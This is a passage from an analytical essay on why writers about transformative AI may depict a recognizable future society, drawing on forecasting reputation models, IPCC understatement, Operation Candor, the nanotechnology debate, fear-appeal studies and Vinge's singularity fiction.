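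The same arithmetic applies to a forecast. Suppose listeners and forecasters both start by giving a strange future a 10 percent chance. A competent forecaster reads the evidence correctly 90 percent of the time, a crank does no better than a coin toss, and both report their reading. The competent forecaster will then predict the strange future 18 percent of the time, and the crank 50 percent of the time. A listener who thought the forecaster equally likely to be competent or a crank will lower the chance of competence from 50 to 26 percent after hearing the strange prediction, but would have raised it to 62 percent after hearing a tame one.

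If the strange future arrives, the listener's estimate of the chance that the forecaster is competent recovers to 64 percent. If it doesn't, the estimate falls to 17 percent. A forecaster who is proved right therefore ends with a better reputation than before the forecast, unlike the adviser whom listeners suspected of bias. But a competent forecaster whose evidence points to the strange future will still give it only a 50 percent chance, because it seemed so unlikely at the start. If everyone had initially given it a 5 percent chance, the forecaster's figure would be 32 percent, and the forecaster would expect to look like a crank more often than not.

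In both the draft and the published model, listeners learn the truth before they need advice again. Readers of an essay about 2035 have to wait years to learn it, and the essay's author has to live with the 26 percent in the meantime. So an honest forecaster has more reason to hide a strange expectation about society than a surprising prediction for next month.

Authors who fear looking biased have reason to hold back any claim on the side they might be suspected of favoring, while those who fear looking foolish have reason to hold back only the most surprising claims. Amodei's essay seems to fit the second fear better, because it keeps a large claim, a lifespan of 150 years, but leaves out the cyberpunk. If Morris's scientist is typical, authors should also reveal stranger expectations as they become better established. A reader can check this by comparing what one person wrote at different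 stages of a career.

### Least drama in climate science

The models show why an honest expert might hold back, but not how often real experts do. The best-documented case is climate science, where skeptics had accused scientists of exaggerating to win attention and funding. In *Climate change prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) collected earlier comparisons between observations and the predictions of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. They concluded that climate scientists tended to understate instead, and called this "erring on the side of least drama".

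| Subject | What the IPCC had said | What the study compared it with |
|---|---|---|
| Sea level | Under 2 mm a year in the 2001 report; the 1995 forecast was also low and the 1990 forecast high | A rise of 3.3 mm a year from 1993 to 2006 |
| Temperature | Forecasts in four reports | Lower than the 1990 forecast, in line with the next three taken together |
| Arctic summer sea ice | Simulations in the 2007 report | Faster loss than in any of them |
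| Rainfall | More rain in already rainy areas | Faster change than predicted |
| Hurricanes | Stronger storms likely | A later expert review with similar conclusions |
| Thawing permafrost | No allowance for the greenhouse gases it releases | An estimate that it holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere |

The study's West Antarctic ice sheet example is especially relevant to depictions of society. Before the IPCC's 2007 report, parts of the ice sheet had begun to change much faster than the models predicted. The IPCC's authors could have used the flawed models with warnings, tried several rough estimates, or presented their figures as a probable minimum. Instead, they assumed that the ice would flow at an essentially constant rate through the century, and projected a sea-level rise of 0.18 to 0.59 meters by 2100. They stated that they had left out changes in ice flow, and several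 told the researchers that this was the best judgment possible at the time. Soon afterward, individual scientists published estimates of up to two meters.

Amodei treated work similarly. He expected the present economic setup to stop making sense but could not say what would replace it. Even authors who don't fear ridicule can hold something constant because they have no good model of how it will change, and readers may mistake the placeholder for a prediction.

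Brysse and colleagues mainly blame the norms of science: restraint, objectivity, skepticism, rationality, dispassion and moderation. Scientists demand more evidence for a dramatic claim than for a dull one, and find it more embarrassing to announce a nonexistent effect than to miss a real one. The study cites the dispute over what killed the dinosaurs to show that political pressure could not be the whole cause. No industry had a stake in that dispute, yet many geologists resisted the idea of a giant meteorite, partly because it was so dramatic.

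This explanation differs from Morris's. A geologist who demands extraordinary evidence for a meteorite may sincerely disbelieve in it and say so, in which case the public statement matches the private belief. Showing that people say less than they believe requires other evidence, and the study has only a little, mostly from interviews.

Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, said in 2009 that scientists' best guesses for many recent IPCC scenarios "were actually worse than those in the report". He attributed this to the danger of crying wolf. Neil Harris, an ozone chemist who had contributed to two IPCC assessments, thought each report had underemphasized the more extreme possibilities. He blamed this partly on the fossil-fuel industry's attacks on Ben Santer, a lead author of the 1995 report. Both accounts are impressions of colleagues, but they are direct testimony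 that experts said less in print than they believed.

Scientists had reason to fear the accusation. In February 1992, NASA warned that a major ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. The chemistry behind the warning was sound, but the late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused the agency of ideological panic-mongering, and a NASA spokesman said the agency would issue no further press release until it had "a complete story to tell". A severe ozone hole did form over the Arctic in the winter of 2010 to 2011.

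*Science is the Shortcut* (2013), a blog post by a member of the journal's editorial board, called the claim of systematic bias an insult to scientists' integrity and attacked the evidence for it. Its author counted eleven comparisons in the study: five accurate predictions, five underestimates and one overestimate. He argued that the IPCC's 2007 report alone had 2,744 findings, so anyone could pick a few to prove the opposite. He also quoted former IPCC chair Robert Watson, who said in 2010 that the mistakes discovered in that report all seemed to make climate change look more serious. According to the post's author, the journal asked him to leave the board five days after he published it.

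His count favors the study because it includes all four temperature forecasts as accurate, although the study reports that the 1990 forecast was too high. The hurricane entry compares two expert judgments and the permafrost entry is an omission, so neither tests a prediction against an outcome. Without them, nine comparisons remain: three accurate, four too low and two too high. If each of the six misses were independent and equally likely to be too low or too high, at least four would be too low about one time in three. The evidence is weaker still because three of the six are forecasts of sea level, so the misses are not independent.

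The study therefore gives good reason to reject the charge that the IPCC habitually exaggerated, but only weak reason to believe that it generally understated. It presents the bias toward understatement as a suggestion and calls for more research. The interviews and the ice-sheet decision are more convincing than the scorecard.

Less of this applies to AI than the resemblance suggests. The IPCC works by consensus among many scientists, which the study suggests strengthens the tendency, whereas Altman and Amodei wrote under their own names. Company heads also aren't bound by a norm of dispassion. The study reports no known case of environmentalists attacking scientists for too little drama that was comparable to the attacks on NASA, but critics on LessWrong attacked Amodei for almost exactly that kind of understatement.

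### The case for saying it plainly

By 2025, Yudkowsky had moved a long way from the advice of 1999 and had written *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares argued that people who share their fears should state them openly, and that softened claims are useless at best. He thinks listeners notice when a speaker is ashamed, and when the remedy doesn't match the danger, as when someone who expects extinction asks only for annual reports. He objects to what people leave out, and accepts that an arrogant tone can cause a backlash.

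Soares describes a dinner with an elected official where he had urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest thing any of them said was that future AI might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied that he was more worried that AI might start improving itself within as little as three years and wipe out humanity. If Soares judged the guests correctly, they said less than they believed and misjudged how much the official could take. Soares could not share all the details of such dinners, and other people had suggested to him that the politicians who attend say what they think their supporters want to hear.

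His main evidence is the response to requests for endorsements of the book. He reports it with unusual care, including the failures:

- Of about seven national security professionals, five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time.
- Among well-known people whom the authors could reach through distant acquaintances, such as the economist Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry, most offered a solid endorsement.
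- Famous people who received unsolicited emails rarely answered.
- Most people who work in AI, and most elected officials, declined to comment, though some officials praised the book privately.

Soares calls this "pretty solid evidence" that people are ready to hear about the danger from someone who speaks bluntly. It is solid evidence that authors can write a blunt book without being shunned, which is a better result than Hurford's budget would suggest. But the sample is small, and the authors' table of whom they had approached "quickly devolved into chaos". Nobody offered a softer version of the book to a comparable group, so the endorsements cannot show that a softer book would have done worse. Soares also had a reason to interpret the endorsements hopefully, since he asks readers to preorder the book in the same post.

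The dispute over SB 1047 shows how little an uncontrolled case can settle. This California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. After the veto, one drafter, a friend of his, concluded that a slightly milder bill might have passed. Soares concluded that the bill had failed because it was so mild that politicians took it for ordinary regulation of an ordinary industry. He concedes that the outcome fits both views. The endorsements later surprised his friend, who still was not sure that a bolder bill would have done better, since an approach that works in 2025 might not have worked in 2023.

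A fair test would give two similar groups of readers the same forecast, one in plain form and the other softened, then measure how far they believe it and how far they trust the author on the next subject. The second measurement matters because in Morris's model, what an adviser says now can make readers trust later advice less. Endorsements don't measure that effect, since they show only approval of the present message.

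The officials who praised the book in private also say less than they believe. None of the members of Congress among them had agreed to endorse it publicly when Soares wrote, so listeners' private openness had not yet removed the public risk of agreeing. His evidence is also about the danger of extinction, which is alarming but easy to picture. A senator can take it seriously without imagining any new form of family, property or government. MIRI's results do not show how the same senator would receive an author who expected people to survive in a society that no voter would recognize.

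## Do familiar pictures reassure the public and regulators?

The experts in Morris's models hold back to protect their reputations. An author may also hold back because readers who believed the whole forecast might panic or demand laws. Depicting a future in which people still vote, go to work and swim in lakes could prevent both reactions.

The argument is that a familiar picture makes readers less afraid and suggests that today's courts, agencies and labor laws will still cope after transformative AI. Readers who feel safe and trust the existing laws then put less pressure on legislators to write new ones. Pethokoukis described this last step when he wrote of Altman's "The Gentle Singularity" that resistance dissolves once the future feels inevitable rather than threatening. The essay also gives legislators a reason to postpone new laws without rejecting them. Altman expects the world to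 get so much richer, so quickly, that people will be able to consider policies they never could before, and a legislator who believes this may prefer to wait until that wealth arrives.

Any of these steps can fail. Calm people often still want laws, just as most drivers who aren't afraid of the road want speed limits. A picture of working parliaments might even encourage readers to appeal to their own legislators, which may seem pointless to someone who expects machines to displace governments.

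The motive for reassuring people also varies. An official who fears panic may still want the public to act, but more calmly, while a company that fears regulation would rather the public did nothing. Readers can rarely tell from an essay about AI which motive its author has. The history of nuclear weapons and nanotechnology is more helpful because some of the people involved left a record of how they wanted the public to feel.

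### Operation Candor and "Atoms for Peace"

In November 1952, the United States exploded its first full-scale thermonuclear device. The blast was about five hundred times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb and destroyed the Pacific island of Elugelab. The Atomic Energy Commission planned to announce only that its tests had included "experiments contributing to thermonuclear weapons research". Even this wording bothered President-elect Dwight Eisenhower until an official assured him that the Commission had used it the year before.

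Three months later, Eisenhower received a report from a panel of State Department consultants under J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory. The panel warned that within a decade, perhaps within five years, the Soviet arsenal would be large enough to ruin American society for good. It recommended "a policy of candor toward the American people", including telling them how many weapons there were and how fast the number was growing. The panel thought the danger at the time was complacency, and it did not expect hysteria.

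Hewlett and Holl's official history, *A History of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, reports that Charles Wilson, the secretary of defense, led the opposition to this advice at a National Security Council meeting on 25 February 1953. He argued mainly that a candid account would frighten Americans rather than reassure them. Eisenhower liked the idea of candor, but he also valued secrecy because it kept the Russians off balance. In May, a committee of the council endorsed most of the panel's ideas but left out the size of the American stockpile. Officials would instead describe the growing destructive power of American weapons, perhaps in terms of the square miles one could devastate. They would give numbers for the Soviet stockpile, saying that it would reach the hundreds within two years and later pass a thousand.

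In *Candor And Korea*, the historian Ira Chernus uses the council's papers to show that Operation Candor, as the project became known, was a public relations campaign from the start. So this wasn't simply a case of honest advisers wanting disclosure and nervous politicians stopping them. The project's planners thought military spending could end up too high if people were too afraid, or too low if they weren't afraid enough. They wanted the public to accept higher taxes and an endless cold war. James Lambie, who headed the project, told the White House chief of staff that candidness was "a mere tool". He hoped to teach Americans to live with a "permanent normalcy" of peril.

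The council's committee also wanted government information programs to stress that an atomic weapon "differs only in degree from other weapons". The committee expected that if the public accepted this, the government would be freer to use its military strength. This message is the closest parallel in the nuclear case to depictions of a recognizable society after transformative AI, because it presents something new as a larger version of something people already know. For Eisenhower and his secretary of state, making the bomb seem ordinary was a way to make it usable. Chernus reports that they agreed in March 1953 that the taboo on using atomic weapons had to go.

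C. D. Jackson, a former Time-Life executive who advised Eisenhower on psychological strategy, had the job of preparing a speech. According to the blog post *Drafting the Speech that Would Initiate Operation Candor* (You Might Want to Know), Eisenhower found the drafts too "gloomy", complained that they offered "no hope, no way out at the end", and did not want to "scare the country to death". The post gives no exact source for these quotations, but the White House's *Briefing memo for Saturday's "Candor" breakfast*, dated 2 October 1953, supports the gist. In it, Jackson reminded Eisenhower of his own view that the speech needed more than "attack" and "retaliation". Jackson wanted it to contain "a tremendous lift for the world".

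Jackson wanted to keep the frightening parts, and he thought the existing sections on the bomb and continental defense could go into a new draft almost intact. He also wanted the hopeful part to serve a diplomatic purpose, by making an offer that the Russians could accept if they were at all reasonable and that would not weaken the West if they did. If they refused, the world would blame them for the arms race.

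Other officials wanted to say less. According to *You Might Want to Know*, Lewis Strauss, who became chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission in July, objected that the name "Candor" implied the government had not been candid before. Hewlett and Holl think he also feared that any significant release of weapons information would help the Soviet Union. When the Soviet premier claimed in August that his country had the hydrogen bomb, an adviser to the project suggested using the claim to draw attention to American scientific and industrial strength, according to the Eisenhower Foundation's *Project Candor Adviser Proposes Using Soviet Hydrogen Bomb Claims*.

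In a 1955 letter summarized by the Eisenhower Foundation, Jackson traced the hopeful part to Eisenhower, who had sent Strauss a memorandum in August 1953 proposing an international pool of atomic material for peaceful purposes. The pool became the center of "Atoms for Peace", the speech Eisenhower gave at the United Nations on 8 December.

Eisenhower described much of the danger in his speech. He told the General Assembly that hydrogen weapons had the force of millions of tons of TNT, and that the "awful arithmetic" of the bomb meant no defense could guarantee a city's safety. He did not say how many weapons the United States had; his advisers had already ruled that out in May. He then turned to the use of atomic energy for electricity, medicine and agriculture. American newspapers praised the hope and gave relatively little attention to the warnings, so people who knew the speech only from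 the press would have found it much more soothing than those who read the text.

After the speech, the administration campaigned for the proposal at home and abroad. The Eisenhower Foundation's *Operations Coordinating Board Develops a Strategy to Promote Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace* dates the campaign to February 1954. Congress opened nuclear power to private companies later that year, and the International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957. Meanwhile, the arms race continued as the Oppenheimer panel had feared, and the American stockpile grew from roughly 1,200 warheads in 1953 to more than 18,000 in 1960.

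It is unclear whether the speech calmed anyone for long. The Eisenhower Library credits Eisenhower with bringing the control of nuclear technology to the public's attention, and traces the later public controversy over it to him. If so, the speech increased public demand for a say in how the technology was controlled, which is the opposite of what the reassurance theory predicts. But a presidential library has a reason to overstate its president's influence, and the controversy could also be explained by the fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test, which sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat less than three months after the speech and was reported in newspapers around the world.

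The documents leave little doubt that officials shaped their account of a dangerous technology around the public's fear. They contain much less evidence that the officials wanted to avoid new laws. Eisenhower's advisers were trying to win support for taxes, armaments and a long struggle, so they needed the public to stay somewhat afraid.

### Nanotechnology without Drexler

The nanotechnology dispute is closer to the present one, because it involved a speculative future and a research program that needed public money. K. Eric Drexler had popularized the word "nanotechnology" with his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, which described "assemblers", machines too small to see that would build almost anything by placing molecules one by one. Some could also copy themselves, and Drexler warned that runaway copiers might consume the living world, a scenario people came to call "gray goo".

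In 2000, President Clinton launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a federal program that mostly funded new materials, electronics and medical research. A few months later, the computer scientist Bill Joy argued in *Wired* that humanity should give up some lines of research, including self-copying nanomachines. People now used the word "nanotechnology" for both the program's research and the machines Joy feared could cause a catastrophe.

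Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist and one of the program's most prominent advocates, set out to separate them. In a 2001 article for *Scientific American*, he argued that assemblers could not work because their "fingers" would be too fat to fit around the atoms they had to place, and the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes (the parts of a cell that build proteins) already did something similar. *Chemical and Engineering News* published their exchange of letters on 1 December 2003.

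Smalley ended his side of the exchange by describing a talk he had given to some 700 middle and high school students near Houston, who had written essays beforehand on why they were "nanogeeks". Nearly half of the thirty best essays, which he read, assumed that self-copying nanobots were possible, and most of the students who wrote those were deeply worried about it. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler. He called on other chemists to join him in showing the children that there would be no such monster. Drexler thought this reassurance was dangerous because it confused the public about real long-term security risks and held back American research by spreading the belief that assemblers were impossible.

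Two days after the exchange appeared, President Bush signed a law that authorized about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology research over four years. The House of Representatives had wanted a study of whether "molecular manufacturing", Drexler's term for his central idea, was feasible. In the final text, Congress asked instead about "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves as they do in ordinary chemistry. Drexler's supporters blamed the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group, for the change. Congress still included some strange possibilities in the same law, ordering a study of responsible development that was to consider self-copying machines, the enhancement of human intelligence and the use of nanotechnology to develop AI.

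The National Research Council examined Drexler's kind of manufacturing in its 2006 review of the program. It concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what such systems could do, and recommended funding research that could produce experimental demonstrations. The Council was less certain than Smalley had been, though it was far from endorsing Drexler's ideas.

Smalley said openly that he wanted to calm people, and his side had money at stake. But he also gave technical reasons why the frightening future could not happen, and there is no sign that he privately believed otherwise. Eisenhower's advisers, however, knew that the danger they were downplaying was real. So an author who plainly wants to reassure the public may or may not believe the calm forecast.

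### Does alarm backfire?

Wilson assumed that frightening the public would do harm, and many people who give advice on how to talk about AI assume something similar. Psychologists have studied the question for decades through "fear appeals", messages that describe a threat in order to change what people think or do.

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined 127 articles on fear appeals, covering 248 samples and 27,372 participants. Each study compared people who received a frightening message with people who received a less frightening one or none. The frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behavior in the desired direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, which puts the average person in the frightened group ahead of about 61 percent of the comparison group. The effect is modest, but the researchers identified no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

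The messages worked better when they described the threat as severe and the audience as vulnerable, with no sign that people shut out the most alarming versions. They also worked better when they told people they could do something about the threat. These results suggest a different reading of Jackson's "lift." A speech that describes the danger of nuclear war and then proposes an international agency is both frightening and hopeful, and on this evidence it should move people more than either of the gloomy drafts or a cheerful talk about medical isotopes. An author might keep government recognizable for the same reason, since readers need to picture an institution that could act.

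Most of this research concerns personal risks, especially to health, where the remedy is something like getting tested or vaccinated. Supporting a law on AI is a less direct remedy for a less familiar threat. The results are good evidence against a general rule that fear backfires, but weaker evidence about how a frightening essay on superintelligence would affect support for regulation.

In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of extinction from AI makes people care less about present problems such as bias. In three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, people read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasized its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried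 about immediate harms. Throughout, participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

Some critics think that strange pictures of the future, rather than familiar ones, protect AI companies, because legislators who worry about rogue superintelligence neglect monopoly, surveillance and discrimination. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make a version of this argument in *AI going rogue?*, a review of 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found bold claims with little support, and little discussion of infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. They also argue that the extinction narrative has already influenced policy, citing examples such as a 2023 speech to the European Parliament in which Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about the risk of extinction.

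If Bareis and colleagues are right about the influence, alarm gets results in politics, for better or worse. But a review of academic papers cannot measure what moved legislators, and some of the examples are odd. Bareis and colleagues credit the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, among others, with helping to bring existential risk to the center of American policymaking, although Andreessen has publicly ridiculed the idea. They also describe SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, as distinctly alarmist. Soares, who had urged its drafters to mention extinction far more explicitly, thought it failed because it was too mild. It will be hard to agree on whether alarm works when people disagree this much about whether a text is alarming.

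Hoes and Gilardi's experiments answer part of the distraction argument, since the public can evidently worry about both AI's existential risks and its immediate harms. The argument could still be true of legislators, who have limited time in each session.

None of this shows that a familiar picture reduces support for regulation. To test this, researchers would have to give two comparable groups the same forecast of AI's future capabilities, show one group a society much like ours and the other a transformed society, and then ask both about specific laws. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about the benefits of AI come closest, but they do not tell readers how people will live.

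Opinion polls suggest another problem with the theory. In June 2025, the month Altman posted "The Gentle Singularity", the Pew Research Center found that 50 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021. Only 10 percent were more excited than concerned. In the earlier Pew survey that Pethokoukis mentioned, 58 percent of the public worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI. Many people were still worried after years of mostly upbeat company announcements, though nobody knows how worried they would have been without them.

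Much of this worry is about things that happen in a recognizable society. One reader of Pethokoukis's newsletter reported hearing more fury than anxiety, from people who enjoy working and driving and do not want to lose either. A future with the same rent and bills but no need for accountants would not reassure an accountant who fears for their job, however familiar it looked.

### "Just a tool"

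Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, accused unnamed people of deliberately reassuring the public by spending "tremendous amounts of money" to convince it that AI is "just a tool that will be put to work in our economy". He made the accusation in an October 2025 speech at a conference in Berkeley, published as *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025). He compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, then turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes or a lampshade. With AI, he argued, we turn on the light and find real creatures that are "powerful and somewhat unpredictable".

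Smalley had used almost the same image 22 years earlier to argue that there was no monster. Both men asked the audience to look at the facts, and each was sure what the audience would find. The metaphor doesn't show which of them had the better case.

Clark named no spenders, gave no figures and quoted no advertisement, so his speech contains no evidence for the charge beyond his word. He may have been thinking of Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers, including Andreessen's investment firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had announced more than $100 million in August 2025 to support candidates friendly to the AI industry. But spending money to elect candidates who oppose strict AI laws is not quite the same as spending it to persuade people that AI is a tool. A donor could consider AI the most powerful invention in history and still oppose state regulation. The charge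 is still plausible as a description of what the industry's lobbyists would like people to believe.

Clark said it was time to be clear about what he thought, "hence this talk", which suggests that he had been less clear before. A wider audience mattered, he said, because conversations among the public could lead to "far more drastic policy changes" than conversations among elites, and a public crisis gives policymakers cover for more ambitious measures. If Clark is right that public worry makes stronger laws possible, supporters of such laws have a reason to describe AI in frightening terms, just as opponents have a reason to keep the public calm.

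David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, drew the second conclusion within days, accusing Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulations that would suit it. Between them, the two camps attribute both calm and frightening depictions to self-interest. A theory of motive that fits whatever a company publishes is of little use to a reader. To be useful, it has to identify something a self-interested author would not write.

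Clark also said in the same speech that one of his wife's relatives, a schoolteacher, had described a nightmare about being stuck in traffic behind a car that would not move. The teacher honked and screamed, then realized that the car was a robot and there was nothing to do. Everything else in the dream was familiar, but it frightened the teacher because nobody in the other car could hear.

### When the companies sound the alarm themselves

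Some leaders of AI companies are asking for regulation, which we would not expect if the companies depicted a familiar society in order to avoid it. In his speech, Clark told his listeners to demand laws that would bind his own company. He said people anxious about jobs should "force us to share economic data", and people anxious about misaligned AI should force the companies to publish details. Then, in 2026, Amodei published a long essay on the dangers of AI, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund and taxes on AI companies' earnings, and Altman called for limits on superintelligence.

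These statements fit poorly with a simple version of the reassurance theory, because an executive who wanted to keep the public calm would not invite people to picture a machine that needs an intelligence limit.

A more careful version of the theory, based on which laws a company asks for, still stands. Clark asked mostly for disclosure, which burdens a company somewhat but lets it go on building. OpenAI's economic proposals would fall heavily on governments, which would have to set up the fund and run the safety net, although a tax on its own earnings is a real concession. A limit on intelligence would constrain the companies most, but whether Altman's request for one counts against the theory depends on details such as who would set the limit and whether it would bind OpenAI soon. A general call for rules can also reassure readers that responsible people are dealing with the problem.

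The theory also has to be tied to a particular time, because Altman may have wanted to calm people in June 2025 and to alarm them a little by the end of 2026. His later warnings do not show whether he was sincere or hiding something in the earlier essay, since he could have changed his mind in between. They do make it unlikely that the industry has a standing policy of keeping the public unafraid. Clark's audience also changed. He told a conference of AI specialists that the technology would go further than anyone expected, "other than perhaps the people in this audience", and then published the speech in his newsletter, where anyone, including regulators, could read it.

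## Can a story be told about a society no reader would recognize?

An author must imagine a stranger future before softening it to protect a reputation or calm the public. Novelists who tried to imagine life among superhuman machines often could not work out what would happen, and they doubted that readers would follow the story even if they did. If storytelling is that limited, even an author with no motive to reassure readers or sell them anything would depict a fairly recognizable society.

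### Vinge's wall

Vernor Vinge was a science-fiction writer who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay he presented at a NASA symposium, he predicted that people would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought science-fiction writers had perhaps felt the effects first, because they try to write specific stories about what technology may do. More and more of them felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set their wilder fantasies millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations soon led to something unknowable.

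Vinge was thinking of minds that are better in kind, because machines that only think faster would not create such a wall. A novelist can spend a week writing a reply that a character makes in a second. But Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of living as a dog. A novelist who writes about a superhuman mind has the same limitation as the dog, and extra time does not remove it.

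Vinge met this problem early. In 1962, as a high-school senior, he planned a story about the first man with a direct link between his mind and a computer, with experiments on chimpanzees as part of the background. His younger sister said that, except for the chimpanzee, the plot sounded pretty dull, so he wrote about the chimpanzee instead. As Vinge recalls in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge*, he meant to write "the important story, the one with a human hero" after this one had made him famous. John W. Campbell, editor of the magazine *Analog*, bought the chimpanzee story, "Bookworm, Run!", and printed it in 1966, but he turned down the one about a superhuman person. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang quotes Campbell's note in *Ted Chiang on Superintelligence and Its Discontents*: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

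The story Campbell did buy suggests what he thought an author could write. Its hero, Norman, can search all the US government's files in his head, but he runs away with his favorite books and a typewriter wrapped in a bedsheet, and he takes courage from the heroes of adventure novels. The computer has raised his intelligence to about that of a clever child. Readers understand his fears and often see his mistakes coming before he does.

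James Wallace Harris calls Campbell's rule silly in Classics of Science Fiction's *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence, Can We Describe It in Fiction* (2025), pointing out that Campbell had already published *Slan* and many other stories about superhumans. He also thinks an author can describe what a being perceives and does without knowing what it is like to be one, much as we can study a dog's senses. But his examples bring him closer to Campbell than he seems to intend. The ones that satisfy him involve characters who are still much like us. The engineered people in Nancy Kress's *Beggars in Spain* mainly need less sleep, and the hero of *Flowers for Algernon* only reaches the top of the human range. Arthur C. Clarke's next-stage humans really are beyond us, but Harris complains that they give readers little to speculate about realistically.

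Vinge found ways to tell stories about the far future that human readers could still follow. In a 2003 interview, he told Jayme Lynn Blaschke that he liked grand stories about interstellar empires, but was sad that such empires now seemed likely to belong to a posthuman era, since neither he nor his audience was posthuman. An author can invent a disaster that sets civilization back to technology people can describe. In his own space operas, Vinge divided the galaxy into Zones that restrict how far progress can go. He often saw other authors keeping superhuman minds offstage so that they could still write about "human-size characters". He called these techniques a "bag of tricks" in a later version of *Technological Singularity*.

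Chiang describes a blunter method, which is to kill the superhuman. The boy genius of *The Hampdenshire Wonder* (1911) dies before he can do much. In *Odd John* (1935), a whole island community of superhumans chooses to die rather than fight the rest of the world. This method works when superintelligence is limited to a few people, but it is harder to use on a technology that many large companies are building.

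Vinge's tricks are useful evidence about motive because he also wrote down what he expected. He predicted that the human era would end within decades while he filled his novels with people his readers could understand, and he explained why he wrote such characters. Anyone who took them as his forecast would have badly misjudged what he believed.

Vinge's wall may be less opaque than he thought, though. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose reply to Vinge is quoted in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), believed that we can predict some things beyond the singularity with reasonable confidence, because the world would probably settle into one of several stable states. Campbell's rule is also about minds, not societies. A novelist who cannot follow a machine's reasoning can still decide who owns the houses, whether anyone votes and who brings up the children, just as people can describe life with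 smartphones without knowing how the chips are made.

Vinge suggested one such society. In the kindest future he could imagine, people who declined enhancement might be given "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves". A novel about them could be full of mayors, payrolls and family dinners that were all just for show.

### How readers fill the gaps

Readers add familiarity that the author never wrote. The literary theorist Marie-Laure Ryan named this habit in *Fiction, Non-Factuals, and the Principle of Minimal Departure* (1980). According to *There is no such thing as pure fiction* (Mikkonen, 2011), readers rebuild a fictional world as the closest possible one to the reality they know, unless the text indicates otherwise. Mikkonen credits the principle to both Ryan and the philosopher David Lewis.

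In *Possible Worlds and Cognition*, Ryan explains why readers do this. Shakespeare never says how many children Lady Macbeth had. From the perspective of our world, there is no answer, because she is only a finite number of lines in a play. But a reader absorbed in the story thinks of her as a human being with a definite number of children, and treats the number as missing information. Ryan argues that if readers didn't think of characters as people, it would be hard to explain why they have feelings about them or imagine them living on after the last page.

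Suppose a scenario contains these two sentences: "In 2044 the President signed the treaty that gave the machines control of the power grid. She flew home to Ohio that evening." Neither sentence mentions an election, but most American readers will assume that voters chose her in November 2040 and that she must soon face them again or leave office. They will probably also assume the Senate had a say in the treaty. The author has committed to none of this and may believe that elections ended in 2036.

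If the author then adds that she signed it "in the fourteenth year of her presidency", readers will stop assuming that presidential terms are limited and start to wonder about the voting. But they will still assume that Ohio, the Senate and the airline industry exist, because nothing they have read contradicts that. Readers give up only the assumptions that a strange fact forces them to give up. An author who wants an unrecognizable society must therefore overturn their assumptions more or less one at a time, which uses up words and patience that the plot also needs.

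This is how unstated continuity arises, and it does more harm in a forecast than in a novel. If readers assume that an invented country holds elections, there is no fact for them to get wrong. But Ryan counts speculation about the future in nonfiction as a statement about the actual world, so a reader who assumes elections in a forecast forms a belief about the real 2044 that the forecaster may not share.

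When a text leaves part of its society undescribed, readers differ in what they assume. Someone who has read two hundred space operas may assume a galactic federation, since the genre usually has one. A newspaper essay mostly reaches people who will assume a government like their own, with Congress in it.

### Alien animals with legs

Authors fill gaps from their own world too, sometimes without noticing. In experiments published in 1994, the psychologist Thomas Ward asked college students to imagine, draw and describe animals that might live on a planet elsewhere in the galaxy. Although nobody told them to be realistic, most of the creatures were symmetrical from left to right, with sense organs and limbs like those of animals on Earth. Students also tended to combine features that occur together on Earth. Those told that their animal had feathers were more likely to give it wings and a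 beak, and those told that it had scales were more likely to give it fins and gills.

The bundles may matter most for depictions of society. An author who decides to keep salaries will probably also keep managers, weekends and retirement without having considered any of them. Ward's students, however, were doing a short exercise with nothing at stake, so a novelist with two years and an editor should do better. An ordinary feature can also be a correct guess. Eyes have evolved many times on Earth, so a student who gave an alien eyes may have reasoned well. Perhaps any society with disputes likewise ends up with something like courts.

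In later experiments, Ward and his colleagues found that people produced more original creatures when they thought about what an animal would need to survive on its planet than when they started from particular animals. A writer imagining a future society would, by the same method, ask what a government is for before asking what happens to Parliament. Few of the essays about life after AI begin that way.

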